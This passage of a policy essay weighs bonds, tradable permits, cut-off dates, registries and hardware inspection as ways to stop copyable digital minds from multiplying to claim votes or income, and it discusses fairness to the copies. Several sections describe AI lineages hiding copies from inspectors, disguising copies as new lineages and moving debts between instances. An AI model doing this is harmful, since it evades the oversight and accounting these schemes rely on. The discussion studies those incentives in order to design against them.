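Suppose a more generous rule requires each lineage to guarantee every instance 5 a year. Each instance then costs its lineage 5, and the total number falls from 600 to 120. The lineages still set aside 600, but only 120 of it pays for hardware, and the instances can spend the rest. Counting what the lineage has left over, each instance has an income of 10 instead of 2. If a life is worth living only above an income of 3, total welfare in the logarithmic model rises from −243 to about 144, close to the maximum of 147 that this surplus could produce.

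For a bond to deter copying, the lineage must treat the guaranteed money as gone. A copy that shares Ada's goals might hand back whatever it didn't need, and then the guarantee would hardly deter her. Bonds also favour lineages that are already rich, and they do nothing about votes. A bond may also prove too small, because newer minds could bid up the price of hardware until the money for running an older one runs out.

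### Permits

The government could instead fix the number of copies. Shulman and Bostrom mention permits to reproduce, allocated by quota. The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a market in such permits for humans in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964). Every young woman would receive a certificate for, say, 2.2 children. People could buy and sell the right to have a child in units of one tenth, so those who wanted large families would pay those who wanted small ones.

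Suppose Ada and Ben receive 30 permits each. With 60 instances running, each brings in 20 a year and costs 1, so a permit is worth 19 a year even to someone who has no work for the instance. If Ada has a client who will pay an extra instance 5, a permit is worth 24 to her, and she can buy one from Ben. The total stays at 60, and permits move from idle copies to working ones.

However, somebody has to choose the cap, and a bad choice could cost more than the race. In the earlier accounting market, unrestricted copying led to 300 instances and output of 4,500 after running costs. A cap of 60 would cut that output to 1,620, costing the accountants and their clients 2,880, while the same cap saves Ada and Ben 540 on their race. Exempting working copies would help, but inspectors would struggle to tell them from copies made mainly to claim a larger share.

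A cap on running instances also rewards deletion, because the owner of a single permit gains by shutting down an older mind and running a more productive one. Boulding's certificates were for births, so nobody could recover one by getting rid of a child. Birth licences for digital minds would remove that reward, but these minds need not age and die, so any steady supply of licences would let the population grow without limit.

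If each permitted instance could vote, a rich lineage could buy a majority by buying permits, so a government that allowed permits to be traded would have to allocate votes by some other rule.

### A cut-off date

The law could count only the instances running on a certain day. Copying after that day would bring in nothing, but lineages would rush to copy before it, as Ada and Ben did before their ten-year treaty, because each extra copy could bring in a share for years.

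Keeping the date secret doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose no one receives a per-head payment yet, but Ada and Ben see a 5 per cent chance that the government will use this year's numbers to divide 1,200 a year for the next 20 years. The shares total 24,000, so a 5 per cent chance of them is worth 1,200. If Ada and Ben don't mind risk, they will each run 300 instances this year, and do the same next year if nothing happens.

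A cutoff date in the past is safer, as long as it falls before anyone had a reason to make copies to gain claims. The government would need records from that time, and it would have to convince everyone that it would never choose a later date. Minds created after the cutoff would have no claim of their own, however long they lived.

### Disguised copies

Fixed shares depend on an accurate register of lineages. If Ada can pass off a copy as a new lineage, she gains 200 a year. She could give it a different accent and hobbies while leaving its goals alone. Officials might respond by giving less weight to minds that closely resemble others, but Ada could then change the traits she cared about least. Some copies will also become different people without any deception. An instance that has spent thirty years in another profession may have little in common with the original, and it isn't obvious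 where, between an exact copy and a child, a new lineage begins.

If a tribunal has to decide, Ada and Ben both have a reason to hire lawyers, since recognition would bring Ada 200 and cost Ben 200. If legal spending works as in a Tullock contest, each spends 50, so together they use up 100. Six disputes of this size would waste as much as the original race.

The government could ration recognition of new lineages. If two lineages shared a surplus of 1,200, it might admit a third once the surplus reached 1,800, so that each would still get 600. At 2 per cent growth a year, that would take about 20 years, a long wait for a mind that already considers itself independent.

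In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an *algorithmic corporation*, a company that humans own and AIs run, which can hold property and be sued in its own name. An AI that copies itself has to let the copy use the company's existing assets, because the copy has none of its own. Any AI with the company's master key can spend the company's money, so the AI in charge has good reason to share full control only with others that have the same goals. Courts then don't need to know how many instances are inside the company or which ones descend from which.

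The AIs might still set up a separate company for each instance. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and the capital each company needs would discourage this, and that splitting up would hamper the work. This is plausible for legal liability, which is their concern, because an extra company doesn't entitle anyone to more money. But if each company received a share of the surplus, Ada would pay anything below 200 a year to register a second one.

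They also show why treating one agent as several can cause problems. In their example, Anna and Betty are identical twins who are both satisfied as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, and may give her own money to Betty so that the victims can't claim it. Two instances of Ada with the same goals could do something similar, such as leaving all the debts with one and all the assets with the other.

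### Hidden copies

Under the head-count rule, Ada has no reason to hide a copy, because it must be declared to collect a share of the surplus. Charges and permits give her a reason, because a hidden copy can work for her without her paying. She may also register copies that she never runs, much as Nigerian politicians inflated the census. Inspectors therefore have to look for both hidden copies and false registrations.

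*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that ties each AI agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. When an agent copied itself, the copy would get its own entry beneath the original's, and participating services would refuse to deal with any copy that lacked one. The system could limit the total number of copies and slow their growth. If the owner withdrew the original's authority, its copies would lose theirs too. Blycha and colleagues plan to compare different versions of these controls in a simulation.

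They also argue against waiting, because an agent created before registration begins has no record of who made it, and nobody can trace its copies back to it. The longer a country delays, the smaller the proportion of agents it can govern. Untraceable copies would be especially a problem for fixed shares, since one lineage could be registered as hundreds of separate ones.

Refusing service works when an unregistered copy needs to trade or use a public service, but it does little about a copy that works entirely inside its owner's computers. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think society must be able to monitor privately owned hardware, partly to prevent the abuse of minds that nobody outside can see. They suggest a digital inspector that has full access to a computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories of the visit. Everyone could read the inspector's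 code to check how it works. Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography may make some things easier to hide.

Ending the race between Ada and Ben saves them 598 a year, so an inspection system that costs them more than that leaves them poorer. With three humans and one lineage, copying wastes only 57, and the better argument for inspection is that it could raise the humans' income from 60 back to 900. Heavier fines can make up for fewer inspections. If inspectors find one hidden copy in twenty, a fine of 180 is enough to cancel the gain from evading a charge of 9.

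### Countries that don't take part

Hanson expected that, without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay uploads until another country developed them. Even a world government might miss covert copying. Blycha and colleagues likewise list the danger that strict licensing will push AI development into places that don't require licences.

How much copying abroad matters depends on the rule. If Ada's lineage has a fixed share at home, copies she runs abroad don't increase that share. If she pays a charge on every working copy, she has a reason to move them abroad, and if she does, the country loses both their work and the revenue. Copies abroad could still help her in a fight, whatever share the law at home gave her.

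Governments might have their own reasons to allow copying. If two countries divided 1,200 a year in proportion to population, each government would be in the same position as Ada and Ben. A country that limited copying among its residents would lose income to one that didn't. Fixed shares within each country would not prevent this race unless the countries also agreed to fixed shares between themselves.

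### Is a small share fair to the copy?

If a lineage of 300 instances shares one vote, each instance has a three-hundredth of a vote, and none of the copies chose this. Shulman and Bostrom accept that two minds with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. It seems odd to combine that principle with a rule that gives a mind less because it is a copy.

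Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. A doctor may give a scarce treatment to a younger patient who will benefit more from it, without thinking that the older patient matters less. They add that practical reasons, such as deterring illegal mass copying, can outweigh equal treatment.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest guarding against prejudice by asking whether we would accept the same rule for non-digital minds in the same circumstances. They expect that humans who could duplicate themselves would limit duplicates' votes, and conclude that similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds.

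This is a good answer to the charge that the rule discriminates against machines, but a weaker answer to a copy that objects to its small share. A law isn't fair just because people would adopt it, and the people adopting this one would be originals. Many countries once restricted the inheritance rights of children born outside marriage, partly to discourage such births, and later stopped because the children had done nothing wrong. A copy could likewise object that it had done nothing wrong.

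The complaint is weaker when Ada copies herself voluntarily and the two instances share equally. Before the copying, she knows that each will have half a vote, and both will remember agreeing to it. She would have less right to agree on the copy's behalf if she kept the whole vote. When a company makes the copies, perhaps none of the minds affected agreed to anything. A charge or bond is fairer in that case, because the company pays before the copy exists.

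*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI that a company has created with a mind like an ordinary adult human's. She can't vote, own property or make contracts. The paper argues that this plausibly wrongs her, because as a rational agent she has a strong interest in having a say in arrangements that affect her. If 300 instances share one vote, each does have some say, since they can divide the vote when 200 favour one policy and 100 another. But each still has less political power than a human with a whole vote, and what the instances have in common justifies this less the longer they live apart.

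### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Some rights give little reward for copying. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people hold property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. If the law lets every instance own property, a new Ada still owns nothing until she earns something or someone gives it to her. Creating her takes no property from Ben, though giving her a vote or stipend would reduce his share. The paper also considers a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would bar anyone from reloading a saved copy that had objected to being reloaded. It doesn't favour granting as many rights as possible, because some could make it easier for AIs to take power.

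The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from AI, similarly distinguishes "thin" legal personhood from a "thick" kind that includes political rights. It notes that UFAIR, a group campaigning for AI rights, is asking for the thick kind. It also says copying is a problem that does not arise when the law treats a company or a river as a person.

Hoel and Aguirre argue that granting AI almost any rights, even the right to run a company without humans, would gradually disempower humans. They want people to keep control of registered AI systems, and developers to choose designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If developers succeeded, a copy would have no interests and so no moral claim to a share. This would also avoid the fairness problem, provided that people could tell which designs were conscious.

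James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Kentucky may join the states that have ruled out AI personhood. State representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that an AI can't count as a person or shield anyone from criminal liability. Such a ban sets every instance's legal share at zero, so copying brings no votes or stipends. It is easy to administer, but if digital minds with interests like Emma's come to exist, it would leave them with less than even the smallest fixed share would.

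Public opinion may settle somewhere in between. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to predict what citizens would think ten years after the first digital mind is created. The median guesses were that half would support basic protection from harm and 30 per cent would support civil rights beyond that. About 50 people answered, and their guesses varied widely. If the medians are roughly right, voters will be more willing to grant protection, which creates little incentive to copy, than votes, which create a strong one.

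A later legislature might change its mind and give the vote to every instance then running. Lineages that expected this would have the same reason to copy in advance as they would before a cut-off date. A government that now denies digital minds any share could avoid this by also deciding that any share they later receive will go to lineages, not instances.
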